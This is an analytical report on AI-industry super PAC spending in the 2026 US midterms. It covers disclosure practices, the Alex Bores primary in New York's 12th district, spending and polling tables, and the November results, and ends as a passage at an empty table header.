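A super PAC must report whom it pays and what for. Think Big reported paying 96.8 per cent of its spending, more than $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission paid 94.4 per cent, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* points out that both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on political ads. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are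 Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both gave mail centres as their addresses.

The watchdog doubts that two new, unknown companies could supply everything from advertising to consulting. It alleges that they passed the work to established firms, which the super PACs were legally required to name. Those firms may have wanted to avoid being linked to an unpopular cause. They may also have worried about their other clients, since most political consultants work for only one party and this network supports both.

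Bot Mutiny reported that by late October the payments had grown to $21.3 million through Lantern and $17.4 million through Summit Ridge. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The FEC has too few commissioners to act on complaints, so nobody has ruled on the allegation. The Campaign Legal Center made similar complaints against a Republican candidate in Texas and a super PAC active in Democratic primaries, so the alleged practice is not limited to AI money.

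Public First's nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs by the end of March without naming the original donors, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. It gave almost $10 million more to Jobs and Democracy in the next quarter. The sources of this money, about $15 million in total, are unknown, but none of it can be Anthropic's if the nonprofit kept to the terms of Anthropic's gift.

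Transformer found this ironic because Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue for AI. The group refused to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

Voters cannot learn who funded most of Public First's election ads. Leading the Future is more open, because its super PACs report their donors directly, so the funders of most of its election ads are public, though the ads' makers are not. There are still gaps in its disclosure. Build American AI does not name its donors. Perplexity, which is barred from spending on elections as a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a legally separate company. The Brockmans gave as private individuals, which lets OpenAI say that it is staying out of the midterms even though its president is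 one of the largest donors.

### Advocacy or a fight between companies

Anthropic, an AI company, is the largest known donor on the safety advocates' side, even though those advocates complain that AI companies are trying to buy elections. If Public First Action's claims are accurate, it had raised at least $100 million by late July, two-fifths of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's executives and employees also gave the group's main super PAC much of the money it received that spring.

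White told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The two companies compete for investors, staff and customers, and both were planning to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) called the New York contest a battleground for "rival AI companies". The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats them as one industry. It counts over $180 million in political money from "Big AI", a term that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and their leading executives and investors. The center argues that both networks let a few rich people drown out everyone else.

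Anthropic also stands to gain from some of the policies it is paying to promote. As with SB 53, disclosure rules would cost it less than they would cost rivals that publish less. In its July statement, Anthropic supported tighter export controls on chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Both policies may be good for national security, but they would also protect Anthropic from foreign competitors.

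Anthropic replies that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". This was not very convincing in February, when its main domestic request was for disclosure rules much like the ones it already followed. It became more convincing in July, when Anthropic wrote that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should eventually be able to "slow or block the deployment" of models that could cause a catastrophe. Such a power would threaten Anthropic as much as anyone, and the Commerce Department had done something similar in June when it forced the company to withdraw Fable 5. A cynic could answer that Anthropic expects to pass a safety test more easily than its rivals would, and its statements can't rule that out.

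The rivalry theory explains the other participants less well. State officials, child-safety groups and safety advocates were fighting preemption before Public First existed. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave Public First's super PAC more than $2 million. Tech workers also back Guardrails Alliance, a separate and much smaller super PAC that supports strict AI rules. Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections* lists climate and progressive groups such as Sunrise and Indivisible among more than 50 organisations asking politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money. Its organisers also run a boycott of ChatGPT, which suits Anthropic, but most of the groups have long had other reasons to oppose billionaires' spending on elections.

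By the end of March 2026, Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm had provided about two-thirds of the money reported by Leading the Future's main super PAC, and the Brockmans about a third. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, but it also has stakes in many other AI companies and had been lobbying for preemption since early 2025. It would have had reason to fund a campaign against state laws even without OpenAI's feud with Anthropic.

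Company rivalry probably made this fight more expensive and may help explain why Anthropic gave so much, but it does not explain why the two sides disagree about state law. For safety advocates, depending on Anthropic's money is the more serious worry. None of the priorities Anthropic set out for Public First Action in February would stop an American company from building a more powerful model. An organisation that gets two-fifths of its money from a frontier developer may be reluctant to campaign for a pause, even if the donor never asks it not to.

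The accusation can't be proved or disproved for the money that went into elections, because most of Public First's donors are unknown. The largest part of that money was the nearly $10 million that Public First Action gave the super PAC Jobs and Democracy in the spring of 2026, when the PAC was spending heavily to elect Alex Bores.

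## The New York primary over Alex Bores

New York's 12th congressional district held its Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that it was the only race up to then in which both sides of the AI industry had fought each other. The district runs through Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any district in the country. Its congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and the seat is so safely Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to succeed him.

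Eight candidates were on the ballot, and four had a realistic chance of winning. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, represents part of the Upper East Side in the state Assembly. Micah Lasher, an Assembly member from the Upper West Side, had once worked for Nadler. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, had a large following on social media. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, ran on a promise to impeach President Trump.

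### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores entered the race in October 2025, and by late November Leading the Future had made him its first target. He had sponsored the bill its backers most disliked, and he promised to regulate AI in Congress too. The network says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). That position alone does not explain why it opposed a candidate who wanted to write the rules in Congress.

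According to CNBC, Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger RAISE Act than the one Governor Hochul signed. The group supports the final law, and its co-leader Josh Vlasto cites that support as proof that it does not oppose state laws in principle.

Hochul had already weakened the bill by December 2025, but the network spent most of its money against Bores after that. Bloomberg Government reported that the network had spent $1.1 million against him by 19 February. By the primary, it had spent more than $8.1 million.

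The later spending makes more sense as a warning to other politicians. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law. She thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the industry's message was that it would target anyone who led a push for regulation without its input.

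Bores also looked beatable. He was little known, the field was crowded, and a poll in early February put him at 9 per cent. If the network wanted to defeat someone as a warning to other politicians, as the crypto industry had wanted to do with Sherrod Brown in 2024, Bores was a fairly safe target.

### What the advertisements said

At least one early ad argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", the industry's usual case for preemption. Other ads were about Bores himself. City & State (2026) reported that in January 2026 he sent the super PAC a cease-and-desist letter alleging that an attack ad contained false statements about him, and that the group refused to back down. Opponents in a Democratic primary could also use his past work for the data company Palantir against him, though he says he left because of its work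 on immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir.

By June, the two sides had nearly switched messages in their ads. Fortune (2026) described a commercial break during a televised debate in which three of the five ads were about Bores. One, from Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, attacked his character, claiming that he was "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The other two supported him, and one of them drew attention to AI, with a robotic voice introducing itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors".

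These examples are too few to show what share of the attack ads mentioned AI. But the ads' sponsors had a good reason to avoid the subject, because 57 per cent of voters in a March NBC News poll said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. An ad praising innovation would have had to overcome that view.

More serious accusations appeared in *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI risk. The post accused Leading the Future of posing as Bores supporters while calling for violence, and of paying influencers without disclosure. It was written to seek help for his campaign, so its claims need outside evidence. The claim about influencers resembles what WIRED found about the network's nonprofit.

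### How Bores used the attack

Bores presented the attack as a reason to vote for him. In May he publicly challenged Leading the Future, and The Verge (2026) took the episode as a sign that AI super PACs were becoming political liabilities for their own side. A week before the vote he published an article in The Nation. Its headline put Silicon Valley's spending against him at $10 million, somewhat more than the final filings show. The summary on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026) page said the result would show every other politician whether anyone could challenge AI.

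National attention brought Alex Bores donations from outside New York. As of February, 12 per cent of the money his campaign had raised came from the district, and he had raised more in Berkeley, California, than in Manhattan, according to City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* (2026). By early June, employees of five large AI companies had given him about $357,000, roughly a tenth of his total, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Anthropic's staff gave the most, $186,000. OpenAI's staff gave $57,500, although the company's president was helping to pay for the attacks on him.

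Bores's own fundraising was still unremarkable. By 3 June he had raised $3.7 million, more than Lasher's $2.6 million but less than Schlossberg's $3.9 million or Conway's $6.6 million. The attack helped him far more by bringing in super PACs that supported him. These included Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC; You Can Push Back, which belonged to the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic; and two smaller groups, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance.

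Lasher and Schlossberg attacked Bores over this support and said he would be a puppet of the crypto industry. He had presented himself as the victim of technology money, but more of it was now supporting him than opposing him.

### Who spent how much

Published totals for spending on the race range from $21.3 million to $27.4 million, mainly because some count only the two big networks and others count every AI-related group. Nearly all agree on the amount spent against Bores, which AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* puts at $8.15 million.

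| Count | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks, using Sledge's total | $13.15 million (by subtraction) | $8.15 million | $21.3 million |
| Two networks, using the figure in Transformer's tracker | $15.03 million | $8.15 million | $23.18 million (by addition) |
| All AI-related groups, from AInauten | $19.26 million | $8.15 million | $27.41 million |

The commonly cited figures of $8 million against Bores and $15 million for him, which Stan also uses, match the middle row. The middle and bottom rows differ by $4.23 million, which the smaller groups' spending can explain. Larsen pledged $3.5 million, Dream NYC had spent about $580,000 by early June, and Guardrails Alliance reported at least $285,000 that month. These add up to $4.37 million, slightly more than the difference, but Larsen may not have spent his whole pledge. If Jobs and Democracy had spent only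 $13.15 million, the smaller groups would have had to spend $6.1 million, so the $27.4 million count probably uses the higher figure for Jobs and Democracy.

The difference of about $1.9 million between the first two rows is harder to explain, because both describe the same super PAC. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) cites $13 million from White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, while the Transformer tracker gave $15.03 million on 1 December. One possible cause is double counting. Tech Influence Watch's *Recent expenditures* (2026) lists six digital ad purchases by Jobs and Democracy of exactly $294,142 each between 15 and 17 June. These could be six separate purchases, or the group could have reported some of them more than once, and trackers may treat such entries differently. The super PAC's total spending of $20.07 million by the end of September is consistent with either figure.

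The filings also show that the money for Bores arrived late. On 10 June Think Big (2026) reported spending $6.46 million on the race, and Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported $3.90 million. In the last two weeks Think Big added about $1.7 million, while Jobs and Democracy added between $9 million and $11 million, at least two-thirds of its total spending on him.

Besides the AI money, Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million into supporting Lasher, according to Rogelberg. Adding Think Big's spending brings the outside money that hurt Bores to about $18 million, nearly as much as the $19 million that helped him.

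### The vote and the polls

Lasher beat Bores by 41,940 votes to 37,637, a margin of 4,303 out of almost 108,000 votes. Schlossberg finished a distant third. Nina Schwalbe, a scientist whom few polls included, came fourth with 7.2 per cent, ahead of Conway.

Schlossberg led most of the February polls. Democratic polling firms conducted all the polls below except Emerson College's, and the margins of error were mostly between four and six points.

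| Poll, 2026 | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, 4–9 February | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% |
| Schoen Cooperman, 22–25 February | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Public Policy Polling, 26–27 February | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| GQR, 25 February–2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
| Hart, 9–13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| Honan, 16–22 April | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% |
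| Hart, 6–9 May | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| Tavern, 11–15 May | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% |
| GQR, 12–14 May | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% |
| Emerson, 16–17 May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| Result, 23 June | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% |

Polls taken in the same week differed so much that it is safer to follow one firm's results over time than to compare firms. Polls by Public Policy Polling and GQR overlapped at the end of February, and one had Bores nine points higher than the other. GQR's polls showed Bores rising from 11 to 26 per cent between early March and mid-May, and Lasher from 11 to 23. Hart's polls showed Bores gaining two points and Lasher six.

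### What decided the race

Bores's support did not fall as Leading the Future's ads ran, though the ads could still have beaten him by slowing its growth. Fortune and NPR both reported before the vote that the attacks seemed to have raised his profile. The ads may have hurt him late in the race. In the four May polls he averaged about 22 per cent to Lasher's 20, a lead too small to mean much, and Lasher then won most of the voters who decided in the last five weeks. Think Big spent about half its money in June, as did others, including Bloomberg, and no poll separates the effect of one group's ads from another's. The result would have flipped if about 2,150 Lasher voters had chosen Bores.

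Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attack backfired. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Nguyen (2026), in *AI tried to bury this politician*, likewise suggested in May that Bores might be the real winner of the fight. If the attack helped Bores, he should have gained more than a comparable rival whom nobody attacked. But Lasher, also a state legislator, started at about the same level and rose almost as fast in GQR's polls and faster in Hart's. Bores was also still at 9 per cent in early February, more than two months after the network made him a target. The attack made him famous outside New York, but there is little sign in the polls that it won him extra votes.

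Local politics explains the result better, since votes largely followed neighbourhoods and endorsements. Lasher won comfortably on the Upper West Side, where Nadler had his base, and did better than expected on the Upper East Side, Bores's home ground. Bores won younger areas, including Kips Bay, Hudson Yards and Midtown. Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg all backed Lasher. Nadler's endorsement probably mattered most, and NOTUS headlined its report *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Bores had the support of Carolyn Maloney, the East Side's former congresswoman, and of several large unions, including the city's teachers. Schlossberg had Nancy Pelosi's endorsement. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who might have moved many younger voters, endorsed nobody.

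The candidates agreed on most policies, which left voters to choose by personality, connections and geography. When an interviewer asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, he couldn't. Voters also cared more about other issues than about AI. In a national Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg cites, AI had gained more in importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

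Whatever effect its ads had on the vote, Leading the Future got little change in policy from the result. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Stan notes that Lasher, like Bores, campaigned on AI safety. On election night he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." The industry did gain something from Bores's defeat, because a member of Congress who has written an AI law would probably do more to shape the next one than a colleague who only votes for it. But it had spent more than $8 million, and Lasher was likely to vote much as Bores would have.

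Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. When Axios asked about it, Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who want a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this restraint as an admission that the network had not caused the defeat. It may equally have been caution, since boasting would have reminded voters that the network had paid for the ads.

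Public First spent far more than its rival, most of it after the May polls showed a close race, but its candidate lost. Kovacevich said the group had wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

### Whether the race deterred other legislators

Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would discourage other state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI. He also claimed, according to Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*, that Democratic leaders were already telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about it. If true, this would be direct evidence of deterrence, though from discussing AI in a campaign rather than from sponsoring a bill. Bores was also seeking votes at the time, which gave him a reason to make the threat sound large.

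Two votes suggest that the ads against Bores did not deter other legislators from regulating AI. On 22 May 2026, after months of those ads, the Illinois Senate passed its frontier AI bill, which included outside audits, by a wide margin. On 4 June New York's legislature, where Bores's colleagues had watched the attack closely, passed a one-year moratorium on new data centres that he had co-sponsored. Neither vote is a perfect test. Many voters dislike data centres, so a moratorium is fairly safe to support, and voting for a bill exposes a legislator less than writing it does.

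Axios also pointed to Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill the White House had helped to stop. He won his state Senate primary the same week after criticising AI super PACs, and he promised to keep working on AI. His case shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and win. It is weaker evidence about Leading the Future, because his opponent on the bill was the administration and he did not face an $8 million campaign.

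The number of new state AI laws fell slightly in the first half of 2026, but vetoes and White House pressure are more likely explanations than one House primary in Manhattan. Deterrence is also hard to observe, because a legislator who decides not to write a bill rarely announces it, and a sponsor who weakens one can give another reason.

Writing a strict AI law brought Bores more than $8 million in attacks and more than twice as much in support. For other politicians, the support is a less reliable precedent than the attacks. Public First's network and its allies spent $19 million on Bores, who had become a national symbol, and they could not do that for every state legislator with an AI bill. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that he saw no similar battle on the horizon.

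The race may have changed the industry's behaviour more than the legislators'. By Sledge's figures, the two networks put 42 per cent of all their primary spending into this one contest, and he suggests that it pushed the industry to lower its public profile. In October even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Most state legislatures had finished their sessions by the time Bores lost, so the bills introduced in early 2027 will be the first real test of whether his defeat frightened legislators.

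## The other 2026 races and the November results

The Bores primary was the most expensive AI fight of 2026, but AI groups also spent on dozens of other races. AI groups spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future and Public First spent roughly $60 million of it, and smaller groups spent the rest. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports more than $20 million in additional spending on state races, mostly from Meta and Google.

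The crypto industry ran its own, much larger campaign. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that crypto committees spent more than $170 million. Some tallies combine the two industries' spending, which gives a misleading picture of AI money. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that nearly three-quarters of the combined money went to competitive races, and that most of it backed losers. But of the $74.7 million she counted on the losing side, about $64 million was crypto money spent on one race, the Ohio Senate contest that Sherrod Brown won. AI groups spent most of their money in primaries and mostly stayed out of close races in the autumn.

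### The primaries outside New York

Leading the Future began well in early March, when three Republicans it had backed with $500,000 or more each won House primaries in Texas and North Carolina. They were Jessica Steinmann, a former Justice Department official whom Trump had endorsed; Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC; and Laurie Buckhout. All three were running in Republican-leaning districts, so Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described the result as "all but guaranteeing three new pro-OpenAI lawmakers", but Buckhout lost in November.

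Few voters would have known that AI companies had an interest in these races. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that at least seven Texas candidates for Congress had received more than $2.8 million in support from AI-linked super PACs, which had neutral names and ran ads that did not mention AI. Gober's win is therefore weak evidence of what Republicans in his district think of state AI laws.

Public First had a harder night. It spent $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, who finished a little more than 1,000 votes ahead and faced a recount. If either network's money saved a candidate in 2026, it was most likely Foushee, since even a small effect would have been enough. But anything else that helped her could also have made the difference, and nobody has measured the ads' effect. Three of Public First's candidates in Texas, the Republicans Alex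 Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, had to go to runoffs. All three evidently won, because CNBC reported in July that Bores was the only Public First candidate to have lost.

In Illinois, Leading the Future backed two former members of Congress trying to return. It spent $1.43 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1.14 million on Melissa Bean, who won, according to a tally by Guardrails Alliance (2026), the tech workers' super PAC that opposes the network. Both ran in Democratic primaries and the network spent similar sums on them, so their different results must be due mainly to the candidates, their opponents or their districts.

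In Illinois, AI and crypto groups hid their interests. Fortune (2026) reported that their ads and fliers promised to fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies, and only occasionally alluded to either industry. Their involvement became a campaign issue anyway. The crypto group Fairshake had the most expensive failure there, spending more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, who won the Senate nomination and then the seat.

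### The retreat in the autumn

In July both networks seemed ready to spend more, and Brad Carson told CNBC that Public First planned to be active in 50 to 60 races by November. Instead, both cut back. By late October they had spent $8.5 million on the general election, about a sixth of what they had spent on the primaries, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

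Most of that went to safe seats, which one party is almost certain to win. Sledge compared spending records with independent race ratings and found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Five per cent of the two networks' total would be about $3 million, less than AI groups spent on Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina. Both figures can be right, because part of the spending on Graham went to her primary runoff, and more may have arrived in the last week.

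Leading the Future was not short of money when it pulled back. Sledge and the campaign finance observers he interviewed think it pulled back because it noticed how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

A shortage of money for elections is the more likely reason for Public First's retreat. Its super PACs had little left after the Bores campaign, and Anthropic's gifts could not be spent on elections. AI's unpopularity explains the retreat less well, because public distrust of AI should have helped a group that campaigns for safeguards.

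Leading the Future's donors were also having doubts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that he had no plans to give the network a second $25 million and described the matter as "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Days later, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Charles (2026) reported on 5 October in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*.

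Altman probably meant that the spending had damaged the industry's reputation without bringing it the policy it wanted. He was speaking a month before the election, so he was not commenting on its results. He can hardly have meant the win rate in the primaries, since nearly all of Leading the Future's candidates had won and Bores, its main target, had lost. He also had a reason to distance OpenAI from an unpopular campaign that its president had helped to fund. Still, his criticism is more credible than a rival's would be, because the strategy had served his own company's interests.

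### The results in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Sataua looked at the most competitive races that drew AI money and found, in Stan's summary, that most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. The table combines her figures with White's. The vote shares are from the counts on the morning of 4 November.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and Building the Future | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
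| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from Leading the Future | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future | Buckhout lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
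| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The AI industry spent more to support Graham than any other candidate in a competitive general-election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used this support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". Sataua put the total at $4.8 million, including money from Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres, while White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money. Both figures come from White's tracker, so the difference may be due to late filings or to which groups were included.

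Public First's losses were smaller but just as clear. In Florida it opposed Leading the Future directly and lost, despite outspending it by more than three to one. In Alabama it had spent $960,000 on Marques's primary in a district redrawn to favour Republicans, but the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, held the seat. Its best result was in Colorado, where the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated Evans. Rutinel had also received $977,000 in primary support from Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back, one of the groups that had supported Bores.

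Buckhout's loss in the general election was another win for the pro-regulation side. Guardrails Alliance, a group outside Public First, spent $612,000 against her, more than Leading the Future had spent supporting her in the primary.

### Why a win rate can mislead

By CNBC's count of 9 July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates. Twenty-five had won their primaries (96 per cent of those decided), Jackson had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. Public First had won ten of its eleven races, or 91 per cent. The two networks disagree about preemption, so their win rates can't both be evidence that voters share their views on it.

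The picture changes if we count only the contested November races in the table above.

| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries decided by 9 July | 25 of 26 (96%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Contested November races | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Share of the money in those November races that was on the winning side | About 4% | About 32% |

Leading the Future's 4 per cent is the $260,000 for Moskowitz out of a total of about $6.2 million, which includes Building the Future's share of the money for Graham. There are very few races, and White still listed two more contested House races, in California and Arizona, as undecided on 4 November. The rates show how much a win rate depends on which races are counted, but they are not precise estimates of either network's skill.

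Like Fairshake in 2024, Leading the Future backed some likely winners. In the spring it pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Fox News described their districts as reliably Republican and noted that Trump had endorsed two of the three. The candidates had primary challengers, so the money could have mattered, but a win by a Trump-endorsed candidate is weak evidence that it did.

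White found a similar gap between easy and competitive races in Fairshake's record for 2026. A spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, the network won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money backed losing candidates.

The lower rate is also biased. It covers only contested November races, where Republicans were weakest, so a network with many Republican candidates will do badly on it. Flint and Buckhout, for example, both counted as winners in July and as losers in November. Their districts had looked safely Republican when the network chose them, but became competitive as the year went badly for Republicans.

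Sledge found that most of the two networks' primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt, so the primary record was not all padding. Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June, and the $1.43 million for Jackson was only about 6 per cent of that. But a third of the total went on attacking Bores, whose defeat had other likely causes. The network often ended up on the winning side, but we can't tell from its record how many of those primaries its spending decided.

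### Party, data centres, candidates and money

The candidates' party best explains the November results. Democrats won all six races in the table that had a Democratic candidate. Ricketts, the only Republican in the table to win, ran against an independent. The pattern held for both networks. Leading the Future backed one Democrat, who won, and three Republicans, who lost. Public First backed two Republicans who lost and opposed another who also lost.

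Other Republicans also lost. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside both networks, spent about $2 million on Senate races in Michigan, Maine and Iowa, and all three of its candidates lost. In Texas, the Republican Ken Paxton lost despite support from crypto money, and White mentions no AI money behind him. Mississippi elected its first Democratic senator in 44 years, Fortune reported. Given these other losses, Graham's defeat in South Carolina needs no special explanation involving AI, though it would have been remarkable in most years.

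Anger over data centres is the next candidate explanation, and the evidence for it is unusually good. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose restrictions or bans in 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts of power and five that banned them outright. The average margin was 49 points, according to Fortune. No swing between the parties could produce a margin that wide, so many Republicans must have voted for restrictions too.

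These voters were mostly worried about electricity and water, noise, and the land the buildings take up. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting over these problems for years. Safety advocates did not start this movement, and a vote against a data centre in Piqua, Ohio, does not show support for audits of frontier models. The measures came from places where people cared enough to put the question on a ballot, so the margins probably overstate national opposition. Opposition is still widespread, and in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

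It is harder to show that this anger decided races between candidates. In Ohio, Brown made data centres central to his campaign and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that the issue helped Democrats win. But the candidates who used it most effectively were Democrats in a Democratic year, so its separate effect is very difficult to measure. In the clearest test within one party, Utah's June primary, the Republican congressman Blake Moore won even though, Axios reported, he had declined to oppose a huge data centre project that his challenger had tried to make a central issue.

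In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article by two organisers from the campaign group Make the Road Action, makes the stronger claim in its title. It cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56 per cent of voters named data centres as a key issue in their vote for Congress. It also points to Michigan's 7th district, where Will Lawrence ran on holding AI companies accountable and unseated Tom Barrett, a Republican who the organisers say had voted to stop states from regulating AI.

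Lawrence's win shows that a candidate can run on AI in a swing district and succeed. The article's broader evidence is weaker. The organisers calculate that about half of the incumbents who took money from the data company Palantir lost, but they do not compare them with similar incumbents who took none. Many Republicans lost their seats that year, so a group of Republicans who shared almost any donor would include many losers.

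The quality of the candidates surely mattered in some races, though there is little systematic evidence about it. Jackson and Bean had the same backer but different results. Figures held a district redrawn against him, which suggests that he was a strong candidate as well as lucky. After the primaries, White was unsure whether voters had rebuked the technology industries or the super PACs had opposed strong candidates. She thinks the November results point more clearly to a backlash, but she bases this mostly on races involving the crypto industry.

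In South Carolina, the AI money gave Andrews a memorable line of attack and may have cost Graham votes, but it may also have bought ads that kept her within five points. No published poll separates the two effects. According to In These Times, Leading the Future pulled back weeks before the election because it worried that its support would hurt the candidates it backed.

Candidates' behaviour may be better evidence of a change than the results are. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that some general-election candidates were competing to appear more supportive of AI safety and regulation. In July, Axios judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. That was probably still true in November, but by then politicians were treating support for the industry as a risk.

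### What the networks claimed

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its rival had lost the race it spent the most on that autumn, and the Democrats, whose senators had all opposed the 2025 moratorium, had won a majority. But Public First contributed little to these results. It spent about a million dollars on the general election, and most of its money in the closest races backed Republicans who lost to Democrats.

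Leading the Future measured success differently. After the March primaries its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it was proud to have backed three future "champions for innovation in Congress", and in July he described the goal as a "deep bench" of them. Two of the candidates it backed, Buckhout and Flint, were not elected to Congress. Candidates in safe seats did much better, and White found that the AI and crypto groups won every race that their candidates were already certain to win.

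Spending on safe seats cannot change who controls Congress, but it can still help a lobby. Sledge suggested that the aim may be to "buy themselves a few friends", since a few members who can stop a bill are sometimes as useful as those who can pass one. This would explain why Leading the Future gave money to candidates who hardly needed it. The strategy depends on the members' gratitude, which campaign filings don't record, and on their being in the majority party. In a Democratic Congress, Moskowitz, whom the network supported with $260,000, may be more useful to it than Graham would have been as a senator in the minority.

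## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The AI industry and its political allies faced safety advocates in eight main contests between May 2025 and November 2026. In the table, "industry" means most of the large companies and investors, because Anthropic often took the other side. The visibility column is a rough judgment of how much press and public attention each contest drew.

| Case | What industry or its allies sought | Main opponents | Visibility | Advocates' task | What each side got |
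|---|---|---|---|---|---|
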